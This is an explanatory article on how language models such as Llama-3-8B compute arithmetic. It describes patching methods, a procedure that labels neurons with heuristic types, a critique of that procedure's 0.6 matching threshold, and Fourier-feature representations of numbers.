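# Sorting arithmetic neurons in language models into heuristic types

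## How a language model adds two numbers

Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal numbers of a trained neural network to explain how the network produces its outputs. Simple arithmetic is one of its standard test cases. A question such as "226 - 68 =" has a single right answer, and researchers can easily generate thousands like it. Nobody programmed the model to subtract, so it must have learned its method from training on text. Studies of several openly available models have traced most of this ability to a small share of the models' neurons. Many of those neurons respond to patterns that a person can recognise, such as a result between 150 and 180, or an even first operand (the operands are the two input numbers). In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) sorted the neurons into a handful of types by the heuristic, or rule of thumb, that each seems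 to follow. Other researchers describe the same computation in terms of waves and helices.

To judge a sorting of neurons into heuristic types, readers need to know what a neuron is and where in the model the arithmetic takes place. The subtraction "226 - 68 =", Nikankin and colleagues' running example, is small enough to follow from start to finish.

### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or short strings of digits from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, has one token for every whole number from 0 to 999. The prompt "226 - 68 =" therefore enters the model as four tokens. The correct answer, "158", is a single token, so the model has to produce all of it in one step, at the position of the equals sign.

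Most neuron studies therefore keep to numbers in this range. The original LLaMA gave each digit its own token, so it wrote a three-digit answer in three steps, and a researcher would have to study each step separately. But written subtraction, as children learn it, works on separate digits, and Nikankin and colleagues concede that a model with single-digit tokens might compute differently.

Inside the model each token becomes a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in the case of Llama-3-8B (the version with 8 billion parameters). The vector passes through 32 layers, and every layer has two parts. Attention copies information from one token position to another. The MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, works on each position by itself. Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*,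 write as

$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

Here $r^{(i)}$ is the residual stream after layer $i$, the running vector at one token position, and $a^{(i)}$ and $m^{(i)}$ are the outputs of attention and the MLP. Because attention and the MLP only add to this vector, an early layer's output remains available to later layers unless something in between cancels it. The final vector is a sum of contributions, so it makes sense to ask how much each one mattered. Attention is divided into heads, 1,024 of them in Llama-3-8B, and each head separately determines which positions to copy from and what to copy.

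### Neurons and value vectors

The MLP expands the residual stream into a wider hidden layer (about 14,000 coordinates in Llama-3-8B), applies a nonlinear function there, and maps the result back to the original width. One coordinate of that hidden layer is a neuron. Leaving out some constants, the output of the MLP is a sum over its neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_n h_n(x)\, v_n$$

The activation $h_n(x)$ is a single number that changes with the prompt, while the value vector $v_n$ stays fixed. A neuron can therefore only add more or less of that one vector to the stream.

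The models differ in how they compute the activation. In GPT-J and Pythia, two older open models, it is $h_n = \sigma(k_n \cdot x)$: the neuron compares the stream with one fixed vector $k_n$, and the nonlinear function $\sigma$ flattens most negative values towards zero. Llama uses a gated version with two fixed vectors per neuron:

$$h_n = \sigma(g_n \cdot x)\,(u_n \cdot x)$$

The first factor, the gate, stays near zero unless the stream points along $g_n$. The other factor can take either sign, so a Llama neuron can either add or subtract its value vector. Arora and colleagues therefore list positive and negative activations separately. For example, one neuron in layer 21 of Llama 3.1 8B promotes odd sums when its activation is positive.

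Some papers, including *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023), instead use "neuron" to mean a coordinate of the MLP's output. The hidden coordinates are the better unit because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, and no comparable operation singles out the output coordinates. On a grammar task (choosing "is" or "are" to match a subject), Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times fewer units to reproduce the model's behaviour when they used hidden coordinates rather than output coordinates.

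### From vectors to answers

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the equals sign by an output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the token with the highest logit is the most probable next token. In the running example, that token is "158".

Multiplying a neuron's value vector by the same matrix, as if the vector were the final residual stream, shows which tokens the neuron promotes when its activation is positive. Researchers call this method the logit lens. For one addition neuron in the last layer of Llama-3-8B, the ten highest-scoring number tokens are 250 to 259, and the neuron is most active on sums in that region. For a neuron in layer 16 that responds to small operands, the method gives 922, 169, 322 and 258, with no obvious pattern. This neuron's value vector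 probably carries information that later layers process, and the logit lens skips those layers.

### Patching, ablation and faithfulness

An activation that goes together with a pattern might still have no influence on the answer, so researchers intervene. In activation patching they run the model on "226 - 68 =" but replace one component's activation with the value that it had on another prompt, say "21 + 17 =". If the probability of 158 falls and that of 38 rises, the component carried something that matters. Nikankin and colleagues score the effect with a formula that simplifies to

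$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right) - 1$$

where $r$ is the right answer, $r'$ is the answer to the other prompt, and the star marks probabilities after the patch. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a patch lowers the probability of 158 from 0.90 to 0.60 and raises that of 38 from 0.001 to 0.002. The two ratios are 2 and 1.5, their average is 1.75, and the effect is 0.75, although the model would still answer 158. The measure is relative, in other words, and it can pick up components that nudge the answer without deciding it. Nikankin and colleagues repeated the scoring with logits in place of probabilities, and the same components came out on top.

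Ablation removes a component's contribution instead of swapping it, by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many prompts. Zero is simpler, but it can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. Using the average over arithmetic prompts removes only the information that differs between them. Researchers can also ablate everything except a chosen set of components. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that setting all but 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B's layer-18 MLP to zero lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 95% to 86%.

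Faithfulness puts this kind of test on a common scale. A circuit is a subset of components that is supposed to carry out a task. The researcher ablates everything outside it, measures performance, and computes

$$F = \frac{NL(\text{circuit}) - NL(\text{nothing})}{NL(\text{whole model}) - NL(\text{nothing})}$$

so that 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model and 0 means it does no better than a model with every component ablated. In the arithmetic work $NL$ is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token. It equals 1 only when the correct answer comes out on top. A circuit with an average faithfulness of 0.96 is therefore very close to the whole model, but on some prompts it must still rank a wrong token first.

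### The route from operands to answer

Stolfo and colleagues were the first to map this route, in 2023. They patched whole MLPs and attention blocks at every layer and token position in GPT-J and three other models, using questions such as "How much is 11 plus 7?". In GPT-J, three kinds of component stood out: the first MLP at the operand tokens and, at the last token, attention in layers 11 to 18 and MLPs around layer 20. This suggested that attention carries the operands to the end of the prompt, where the late MLPs compute the result.

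To test whether the later MLPs at the last token write the result, they patched between questions with different operands but the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Patching a component that holds only the result should then have almost no effect, while patching one that holds the operands should still have an effect. The share of the total MLP effect that came from the later half of the layers at the last token fell from 40.2% to 4.4%, which fits the idea that these MLPs write the result. The share was also small (8.7%) when the model only had to repeat a number from the prompt, so producing a number is not enough to give these MLPs a large effect.

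Their data also contain a finer division. The remaining MLP effect at the last token was largest in layers 14 to 18 when the answer was held fixed, and in layers 19 and 20 when the answer could vary. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025), which describes the model's numbers as helices, found nearly the same boundary in GPT-J by another method. MLPs 14 to 18 mainly read the operands and build the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 mainly read the sum and write the answer. Two quite different analyses put the break at layer 19, which is decent evidence that the break is a property of the model and not a product of the method.

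Nikankin and colleagues then worked out the circuit of Llama-3-8B in more detail. They used four-token prompts without worked examples, and only ones that the model answers correctly, so the circuit describes how the model reaches correct answers. With operands up to 300, the model gets 97% of additions and 96% of subtractions right, but only 84% of multiplications.

The first step happens at the operand tokens, "226" and "68". No important attention head moves information between them before the first MLP, so that MLP processes each number separately. Its neurons add facts about each number to that number's vector. One neuron is active for numbers above 100, such as 226, another is active for numbers ending in 8, such as 68, and a third is more active for numbers near 17 or 170. About 1% of the neurons in this MLP are enough for the circuit to work well.

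Attention heads then copy information about the operands and operator to the last position, the equals sign. One head in layer 16 copies from the first operand, one in layer 15 from the second, and one in layer 2 from the operator. When the researchers blocked all earlier attention into the positions these heads copy from, the circuit worked as well as before. The information copied from the position of "68" is therefore about 68 alone, and the model must first combine the two numbers at the equals sign.

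A circuit that pools the heads needed for any of the four operations reaches a faithfulness of 0.96 on average. When Nikankin and colleagues trimmed the heads for each operation separately, six were enough for addition (0.97), subtraction (0.98) and division (0.96). Multiplication needed 20 and still reached only 0.90. All these circuits keep every MLP whole, so the scores mostly show how few heads matter. The MLPs are sparse too, since about 200 neurons in each later layer account for nearly all of that layer's contribution.

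To locate the last step, where the model produces the answer, Nikankin and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the answer from the residual stream at a given layer and position. The probes succeeded only at the last position and only from layer 16 onwards. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) trained probes on the same model with sums written as Python code and as word problems, and the answer again first became readable at the final token. A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the probe results alone would prove little. Together with the patching results, they suggest that the MLPs from layer 16 on produce "158". The roles of attention heads and MLPs are less clearly separated for multiplication, because its circuit includes heads as late as layer 22.

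### Reading an operand map

The late MLP neurons receive information about both operands. The usual way to see what a neuron does with this information is to plot an operand map, a grid with one cell for every pair of operands under one operation. Each cell's colour shows the neuron's activation at the equals sign on that prompt. For operands from 0 to 99, the grid has 10,000 cells and completely describes the neuron's behaviour at that position.

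Put the first operand on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical. A neuron that depends only on the first operand has the same activation all the way up each column, so its map shows vertical bands. One that depends only on the second shows horizontal bands. Pairs with the same sum lie on a diagonal that falls from left to right, and pairs with the same difference lie on one that rises. The prompt "226 - 68 =" sits on the rising line that starts at 158 on the horizontal axis, along with 258 - 100 and every other pair whose difference is 158. Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron in layer 24 that is strongly active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and its map is a broad rising stripe around that line. (In multiplication, equal results lie on curves; in division they form wedges that fan out from the corner.)

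| Shape on the map | What the activation depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One vertical band | Size of the first operand | First operand between 200 and 250 |
| Evenly spaced vertical stripes | Remainder or last digit of the first operand | First operand is even |
| One diagonal band | Size of the result | Result between 150 and 180 |
| Evenly spaced thin diagonals | Remainder or last digit of the result | Result ends in 7 |
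| One isolated patch | Size of both operands together | First near 40, second near 60 |
| Regular grid of dots | Last digits of both operands together | First ends in 6, second in 9 |

Published maps differ in their conventions. Nikankin and colleagues put the second operand along the bottom, which swaps the vertical and horizontal axes. Arora and colleagues colour the cells by a neuron's estimated contribution to the answer rather than its activation, so a neuron that is active but doesn't affect the answer leaves their map blank.

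Real maps are also less tidy than the table. Arora and colleagues found clean, evenly spaced diagonals for the last digit of a sum, but the maps were noisier for neurons that seemed to track the tens digit, and they suspect that some of these neurons follow the approximate size of the sum instead. The last-layer neuron that promotes 250 to 259 is also hard to classify. Nikankin and colleagues' procedure assigns it to results from 240 to 270, results from 250 to 300, and results with a 5 in the tens place, and all three descriptions fit the map reasonably well. It is unclear whether the visible patterns fall into kinds that are distinct within the model or whether the kinds come from the list of rules that researchers compare with the maps.

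## How neurons are selected and given a type

To sort arithmetic neurons, researchers first find those that affect the answer. They then compare each neuron's operand map with a prepared list of rules and assign the neuron every rule that fits closely enough. The standard version of this procedure comes from Nikankin and colleagues, who posted it in 2024 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. Later studies have reused it with small changes, so its quirks can also affect their results.

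### Choosing the neurons

Nikankin and colleagues select neurons by their patching effect $E$, measured for one neuron at a time at the equals sign. They average $E$ over the prompts of one operation, rank the neurons by this average, and keep the top 200 in each layer. In Llama-3-8B they do this for the 16 layers from which a probe can read the answer, which gives 3,200 neurons per operation.

The researchers stop at 200 neurons per layer because these neurons, roughly 1.5% of the layer, account for nearly all of its contribution.

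Giving every layer the same quota of 200 includes the 200th neuron in an unimportant layer but excludes the 201st in an important one. *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons* (Du, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) instead ranked the neurons of all 16 layers together and kept only 320 for addition. Setting these to zero cut the model's accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, while zeroing the same number of random neurons left it at 92.1%. Patching clearly finds neurons that matter, but this test doesn't show that 320 neurons are enough to do addition, since it takes fewer neurons to break a computation than to carry it out.

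The selection probably favours neurons with broad patterns. With 100 prompts per operation, a neuron that responds to one sum in ten will be active on about ten prompts, while a neuron that responds to a single result may not be active on any.

Patching is also slow. Testing every neuron in 16 layers on 100 prompts takes more than 20 million runs of the model. Naganna and colleagues therefore make a shortlist with an approximation called attribution patching:

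$$E \approx (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ is the neuron's activation on the original prompt, $a'$ is its activation on the other prompt, and the derivative is the rate at which the measured effect $m$ changes with the activation. One backward pass gives this derivative for all neurons at once. The researchers shortlist 2,000 neurons per layer, measure their exact effects by patching, and keep the best 200. They rank the shortlist by the mean effect plus one standard deviation. Adding the standard deviation favours neurons whose effect varies between prompts, although the researchers intended to favour large and consistent effects. Favouring varied effects may still help to find neurons that respond only to certain numbers.

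The operations rely on largely the same neurons, though the selected sets are not identical. Nikankin and colleagues measure the overlap as intersection over union, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. It ranges from 52.3% for addition and division to 55.8% for addition and subtraction, with an average of 54%. At that average, two sets of 3,200 neurons have about 2,240 in common, or 70% of each set. By comparison, two random picks of 200 neurons from one layer would share about three. The researchers conclude that roughly 45% of each operation's important neurons are unique to it, but that figure is the share of two operations' pooled neurons that belong to only one of them. They sort each operation's neurons separately, and a neuron can have one type in addition and another in subtraction.

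### The list of rules

Nikankin and colleagues made their list of heuristic types by looking at operand maps and naming the patterns they recognised. In the digit patterns below, a dot stands for any digit, and shorter numbers get leading zeros.

| Type | The neuron responds when | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the result lies in an interval | Length 10, 30, 50 or 100 (in division 2, 10 or 100) |
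| Modulo | An operand or the result leaves remainder $m$ on division by $n$ | $n$ = 2 to 9, 11, 13 or 15, with every possible $m$ |
| Digit pattern | An operand or the result has certain digits in certain places | Three places, such as "..7", "1.2" or "005" |
| Identical operands | The two operands are equal | None |
| Multi-result | The result is one of a few unrelated values | Division only, with 2 to 4 values |

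The list of moduli omits 10 and 100 because remainders on division by them are the last digit or last two digits, which the digit patterns already cover. The researchers dropped 12, 14 and every other value from 16 upwards because no neuron passed the test for them.

Range rules come from a grid of intervals. For intervals of length $L$, the paper gives the spacing between starting points as $\max(\lfloor L/3 \rfloor, 10)$, so longer intervals overlap. This formula gives steps of 10, 10, 16 and 33 for the four lengths. But the paper's labels include "250 to 300" and "100 to 200", and 250 is not a multiple of 16, nor is 100 a multiple of 33. The actual grid presumably used slightly rounder numbers than the formula gives.

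For the multi-result type, the procedure derives the rule from the neuron's own behaviour. It takes the division prompts whose answers the neuron promotes most and searches for two to four results that account for most of them. For one neuron in layer 24, it found the set 1, 2, 7 and 8. A rule fitted to a neuron in this way will match it more easily than a rule fixed in advance.

The list includes 83 modulo rules for each operand and 83 for the result. It also includes up to 1,330 digit patterns, because each of three places can hold one of ten digits or a dot.

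Nikankin and colleagues also separate direct heuristics, which promote answer tokens, from indirect ones, which respond to an operand and supply information to later layers. A neuron in layer 17 is an example of an indirect heuristic. On addition prompts, it responds to operands that leave remainder 2 when divided by 5, and nine of the ten number tokens that its value vector promotes most end in 2 (542, 792, 372 and so on). If both operands leave remainder 2, their sum leaves remainder 4 and ends in 4 or 9, so the neuron is not promoting the answer. It seems to pass on a fact about the operands, represented in the same way that the model represents output digits.

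### Matching a neuron with a rule

To test one neuron against one rule for one operation, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. Build the neuron's operand map from every prompt of the operation.
2. If the rule concerns the result, multiply each cell of the map by the logit that the neuron's value vector gives to the correct answer for that cell. If the rule concerns an operand, leave the map as it is.
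3. List the prompts that satisfy the rule, and call their number $k$.
4. List the $k$ prompts with the highest values in the map.
5. Count the prompts that are on both lists and divide by $k$. If the score is at least 0.6, attach the label.

With $R$ for the set of prompts that satisfy the rule and $T_k$ for the neuron's top $k$ prompts, the matching score is

$$s = \frac{|T_k \cap R|}{k}, \qquad k = |R|$$

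One rule for subtraction is "result between 150 and 180". With operands from 0 to 300 and no negative results, there are 45,451 prompts. A difference of $d$ arises in $301 - d$ ways, and summing these from 150 to 180 gives 4,216 prompts that satisfy the rule, such as "226 - 68 =". If, to use invented numbers, the neuron's activation on this prompt is 3 and its value vector gives "158" a logit of 0.2, the prompt's cell gets the value 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. After filling in all the cells, the algorithm takes the 4,216 with the highest values. If at least 2,530 of these are for prompts that satisfy the rule, the neuron belongs to the range type.

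Step 2 matters because Llama neurons can have negative activations. An activation of -3 and a logit of -0.2 again multiply to 0.6, which promotes 158, but ranking by activation alone would put this prompt near the bottom. For example, Du and colleagues plot a neuron that distinguishes sums ending in 7, and its activations run from about -5 to 2.

The multiplication also changes what a label means. All prompts with the same answer get the same logit, so part of the pattern in the multiplied map comes from the value vector. A neuron that is more active when the first operand is large, and whose value vector promotes numbers ending in 7, could be labeled "result ends in 7" even though its activation doesn't depend on the last digit. A result label therefore describes what the neuron contributes to the answer, and the raw map may look different. The logits also come from the logit lens, which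 is less reliable for neurons in layer 16 than in the last layer.

With this procedure, Nikankin and colleagues give at least one type to 91% of the 3,200 neurons selected for each operation. That percentage depends on the threshold. There is no independent list of correct types, so the researchers inspected neurons by hand, estimated how often each threshold produced false labels and missed real ones, and chose 0.6 as a compromise between the two errors. They do not report the estimated error rates.

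### What a score of 0.6 is worth

A neuron can score above zero on a rule that has nothing to do with it. Suppose that a neuron ranks all $N$ prompts at random. Each of the $k$ prompts that satisfy the rule then has a chance of $k/N$ of landing among the neuron's top $k$. On average $k \times k/N$ of them will do so, and dividing by $k$ gives an expected score of

$$\mathbb{E}[s] = \frac{k}{N}$$

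A random neuron's average score on a rule is the share of prompts that the rule covers. Additions with operands from 0 to 300 give 90,601 prompts. "First operand is even" covers 45,451 of them, so a random neuron scores 0.50 on average. "Result ends in 7" covers 9,060, for an average score of 0.10. Both rules have the same pass mark, so a neuron must score 0.10 above chance to pass the first and 0.50 above chance to pass the second.

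The problem with broad rules is that a neuron can score 0.6 with only a weak preference for the prompts that satisfy the rule. A random neuron would practically never reach 0.6 by luck, because with this many prompts the scores of random neurons hardly vary (the standard deviation for the even-number rule is about 0.002). The last column of the table shows how weak the preference can be. It assumes that a neuron's activation is bell-shaped noise plus a fixed boost on the prompts that satisfy the rule, and gives the boost needed for a score of 0.6, in standard deviations of the noise.

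| Rule for addition, operands 0 to 300 | Average score of a random neuron | Boost needed to reach 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| First operand is even | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| First operand between 0 and 100 | 0.34 | 1.1 |
| Result between 250 and 300 | 0.16 | 1.7 |
| Result ends in 7 | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| Result ends in 64 | 0.01 | 2.9 |

A neuron with a boost of half a standard deviation for even numbers has almost the same range of activations for odd and even operands, and few people would pick it out by eye as an even-number detector. A neuron with a boost of one and a half standard deviations for sums ending in 7 has a much clearer preference, yet it gets no label. One simple repair would be to rescale the score so that chance counts as 0 and a perfect match as 1:

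$$s' = \frac{s - k/N}{1 - k/N}$$

On this scale the same raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.20 for the even-number rule and 0.56 for "result ends in 7".

The test is stricter for narrow rules, which may have affected which rules made the list. One subtraction neuron in layer 29 is labelled "result divisible by 8", but the ten number tokens it promotes most, including 192, 384, 288 and 336, are all divisible by 16. Nikankin and colleagues report that no neuron passed the test for divisibility by 16 or above, but a rule for 16 covers only about one prompt in sixteen, so it is harder to pass than the rule for 8.

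At the other end, some rules are so broad that every neuron should pass them. Two lists that each contain more than half of all prompts must overlap, and their smallest possible score is $2 - N/k$, which is above 0.6 once a rule covers more than about 71% of the prompts. "Result is even" covers roughly three quarters of all multiplications, because a product is even whenever either factor is even, and "result between 0 and 100" covers more than 99% of the division prompts. Both labels appear in the paper's examples, but the paper also shows one multiplication neuron and one division neuron without any label, so the code must differ in some way from the printed steps.

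Counts from Naganna and colleagues, who applied the same method and threshold to a smaller set of important neurons, suggest that broad rules affect how many neurons get a label. In Llama-3-8B, 594 of 784 addition neurons and 424 of 768 division neurons got a label, compared with all 733 multiplication neurons. All multiplication neurons also got a label in two smaller Llama models (573 and 299 neurons). Multiplication neurons may be that easy to describe, but the 100% rate looks more like the result of a generous test, because multiplication is the operation for which the "even" rule lets everything through.

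The same problem arises in research on neuron labels in general. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 ways to score a description of a neuron. In one example, there are six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that is active only for pets. If the score is the share of the neuron's active pictures that fit the description, "pet" and "animal" both get a perfect 1, so the score cannot show that "animal" is too general. Intersection over union gives "animal" only 0.5.

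The matching score used for arithmetic neurons does no better on this example. "Animal" applies to all six pictures, and the neuron's top six are also all six, so the score is 1. The score has this weakness because the cutoff for counting a neuron as active changes with the rule. An addition neuron counts as active on 45,451 prompts when the rule is "first operand is even" and on 9,060 when it is "result ends in 7".

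This does little harm for narrow rules. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest checking a correct description by adding wrong cases to it and seeing whether the score falls. If a neuron responds to every sum ending in 7 and to nothing else, adding an equal number of random other sums to the rule lowers its score from 1 to about 0.56. That is below the 0.6 threshold, so the neuron loses the label. For a perfect even-number neuron, the same change makes the rule cover every prompt, and the score stays at 1. Digit-pattern labels therefore deserve more trust than labels for parity or very long ranges. The 0.6 threshold is still modest for any rule, because with two lists of the same length it corresponds to an intersection over union of only 0.43.

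### Several labels for one neuron

The algorithm tests every neuron against every rule and keeps all the matches, so many neurons have several labels. Naganna and colleagues count 808 result-pattern labels, 596 result-modulo labels and 387 result-range labels among their addition neurons, along with smaller groups. In total, the 594 labelled neurons have about 2,300 labels, or nearly four each on average.

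Neuron 9208 in layer 31 (31,9208), the last-layer neuron from the previous section that promotes 250 to 259, has two range labels and one for a 5 in the tens place. These three labels can't all be rough descriptions of a single bump around 255. A neuron whose contribution peaked for sums near 255 and fell off evenly on both sides would score about 0.98 on the range 240 to 270 and 0.62 on the range 250 to 300, so it would pass both.

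The tens-digit rule, however, covers 9,060 prompts, with sums in the 50s, the 150s, the 250s and so on to the 550s. Only 2,555 of them have sums in the 250s. The rest of the imaginary neuron's top 9,060 prompts would have sums such as 245 and 265, so its score would be 0.28. For the real neuron to reach 0.6, many sums in the 150s or 350s, for example, must rank above sums much closer to 255. The neuron responds most strongly to one region and more weakly to other sums with a 5 in the tens place, a pattern that a wave repeating every 100 could produce. Each of the three labels describes only part of this pattern.

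The two range labels result from the grid's overlapping intervals. Intervals of length 30 start 10 apart, so neighbouring intervals share about two thirds of their values. A neuron that responds perfectly to first operands from 150 to 180 also scores 0.68 on both "140 to 170" and "160 to 190". The threshold is 0.6, so the neuron gets three labels. The printed steps for lengths 50 and 100 are also about a third of the length and have the same effect.

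Other labels coincide for mathematical reasons. A subtraction neuron in layer 30 counts both as an identical-operands neuron and as a digit-pattern neuron for the result "000". These two rules select the same prompts because a difference is zero exactly when the operands are equal. A multiplication neuron in the same layer has three labels: first operand divisible by 13, second operand divisible by 13, and result divisible by 13. Because 13 is prime, the product is divisible by 13 only if at least one operand is.

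A range and a digit pattern can also describe the same results. For example, the results from 200 to 299 are those with 2 in the hundreds place. The matching score cannot distinguish these two descriptions because they cover the same prompts. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) explains the late MLPs as separate groups of neurons for each digit of the result, which would favour the digit description.

Some combinations of labels are odd. One multiplication neuron in layer 31 has the label "result divisible by 5", which seems fair because the ten number tokens it promotes most all end in 0 (320, 360, 770 and so on). But it also has the labels "result ends in 5" and "second operand is 10". A reader who saw only "result ends in 5" would misunderstand what the neuron does.

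The same neuron can appear in several groups, and several times within one group, so a count of range, modulo and digit-pattern labels does not give the number of neurons of each kind. For example, the set has 784 neurons but 808 result-pattern labels. The counts also depend on how finely the grid divides the ranges, since halving the step between intervals would produce more range labels without any change in the model.

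### What the labels leave out

The score depends only on how prompts rank by activation, not on how much the activations differ. One neuron might be strongly active for first operands up to 50 and silent above that, while another's activation falls steadily as the first operand rises from 0 to 300. Both neurons have the same prompts in their top sixth, so both get a perfect score on "first operand between 0 and 50". The second neuron also gets a perfect score on "0 to 100" and any other range that starts at 0. A neuron in layer 16 has both labels, so it may well have a gradual preference for small operands, with no boundary at either 50 or 100.

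For very narrow rules, the score depends on only the top few entries in the ranking. For example, 0 + 0 is the only addition problem with the result "000", so $k$ is 1. Any neuron whose highest value is at 0 + 0 scores 1 on this rule, even if it just has higher values for small numbers in general.

Labelling also moves a neuron's boundaries to the nearest interval on the list. Nikankin and colleagues mention that a neuron responding to second operands from 105 to 205 would get the label "100 to 200". The match is close, with a score of about 0.95, but the label no longer shows where the neuron's interval begins. An error of 5 is harmless for most purposes, but it is a problem for anyone studying whether the model's own boundaries tend to fall on round numbers, because the procedure rounds the boundaries in the labels. And since a label allows up to 40% of the prompts to disagree, a neuron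 labelled "first operand is even" may be inactive on a particular prompt with an even first operand, such as "226 - 68 =".

Which neurons get a type also depends on the rules researchers test. Du and colleagues applied the same threshold to their 320 addition neurons but used only 30 rules, one for each digit in each place of the result. Only 66 neurons, about 20%, got a label. They take this as a sign that the most strongly activating prompts give an incomplete picture, and note that a simple linear classifier can predict the digits of the result from the 320 activations with over 90% accuracy. But the classifier combines all the neurons, so it can succeed even if few individual neurons track a digit. Much of the drop from 91% to 20% must come from the shorter list, which has no rules about moduli or operands.

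Even the long list contains no rule that sets a different condition for each operand, such as "the first operand ends in 6 and the second in 9". A neuron that responded to exactly these pairs would score about 0.18 on "first operand ends in 6" and about the same on "result ends in 5", so it would get no type, however regular its map looked.

The remaining 9% of selected neurons, nearly 300 for each operation, match none of the heuristic types. Nikankin and colleagues looked at some of them and could not clearly identify a pattern. For example, one addition neuron in layer 22 most strongly promotes 844, 839, 568 and 216. A subtraction neuron in layer 19 hints at a pattern, since its top ten numbers (344, 3, 444, 509, 4, 456, 445, 2, 333 and 5) are mostly very small or contain 3s and 4s. These neurons passed the same patching test as the labelled ones, so they affect the answers, and Nikankin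 and colleagues say they may follow heuristics that people cannot yet recognise.

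## Numbers represented as waves and helices

The heuristic types describe a number by yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is even, ends in 7, or lies between 150 and 180. Another line of research describes the same number as a position on each of several circles. The circles are patterns in the residual stream, and the heuristic types are patterns in the activations of neurons that read from that stream.

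### One number on four circles

Imagine a clock face with ten marks instead of twelve, and a hand that moves one mark for every unit. To show 37, the hand goes round three times and stops at mark 7, so its position depends only on the last digit. The position has two coordinates,

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right), \qquad \sin\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right)$$

where $a$ is the number and $T$ is the period, the number of marks on the clock. Each coordinate is a Fourier feature, a wave that repeats every $T$ numbers. For 37 and four different clocks, the values are:

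| Period | Remainder of 37 | Angle | Cosine | Sine | Distance from 37 to 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 180° | -1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 2 | 144° | -0.81 | 0.59 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 7 | 252° | -0.31 | -0.95 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 37 | 133.2° | -0.68 | 0.73 | 0.06 |

In principle, the 100-mark clock alone can identify any number from 0 to 99. But its marks are only 3.6° apart, and a neural network's internal values are noisy. If every angle may be off by up to 10°, the 100-mark clock only narrows the number down to between 35 and 39. On the 10-mark clock, an error of 10° is less than a third of a step, so the last digit must be 7, and only 37 fits both readings.

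Periods 2 and 5 add distance between numbers with different last digits, but no information, because the last digit already fixes both remainders. If all four circles have radius 1, then 37 and 38 lie 2.40 apart on the four circles combined, compared with 0.06 on the largest-period circle alone. The number 47 is much closer to 37, at 0.62, because both numbers have the same position on three of the four circles. A model that uses such a code imprecisely should therefore miss by 10 more often than by 1. Kantamneni and Tegmark found this pattern in GPT-J, whose wrong numerical answers to addition problems were 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in another 27.9%.

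For single digits, the circles combine into a solid shape. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer model to multiply four-digit numbers and plotted its final hidden states in three dimensions. The ten digits sat at the corners of a prism with two pentagonal ends. One pentagon held the even digits and the other held the odd digits, matching the wave with period 2. Each digit's position around its pentagon matched the wave with period 5, so 7 sat directly across the prism from 2 because both leave remainder 2 when divided by 5. A model with the same architecture that failed to learn the task did not show this shape.

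All four angles repeat every 100 numbers, so they are the same for 37 and 137. To tell the two numbers apart, the model needs a wave with a longer period or some direct measure of size.

### Why base 10 favours these periods

Any pattern that repeats every ten numbers is a sum of waves with periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2, plus a constant. If the training text uses numbers with the same last digit in some similar way, learning several of these waves would help a model predict that text, while learning a wave with period 7 would not help comparably.

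Even the frequencies of numbers in text have a periodic structure. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in a large collection of educational web pages. They then applied a Fourier transform, which splits a series of values into waves and gives the size of each. The transform of the counts had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, probably because people write round numbers more often than others. The same peaks appeared in every pretrained language model the researchers examined and in GloVe and FastText, two older methods that turn words into vectors.

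To check whether the decimal system is responsible, the researchers trained small models only on addition, with numbers written in different bases. In the base-10 model's representations, remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10 were easy to read. In base 15, the readable remainders were for division by 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, no remainders were easy to read, and the peaks fell at arbitrary periods. Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to how the bases factorise. A sum modulo 10 splits into independent sums modulo 2 and modulo 5, and a sum modulo 15 splits into sums modulo 3 and modulo 5, but a sum modulo 16 cannot be split this way because 16 is a power of a single prime.

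### Fourier features and digit circles

Research on waves in pretrained models grew quickly in 2024. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, an older model with 48 layers, on sums of numbers up to 260 until it got 99.7% of unseen sums right. For the question "Put together 15 and 93", they used the logit lens to see how much each layer promoted every possible answer. Plotted against the answer, these scores formed waves. The MLP in layer 33, for example, raised the scores of all even numbers. Across the test questions, the strongest short waves had periods close to 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. For 15 + 93, the five largest waves in the final logits were enough to give the right answer. The long waves raised the scores of numbers near 108, and the short ones raised 108 above its neighbors.

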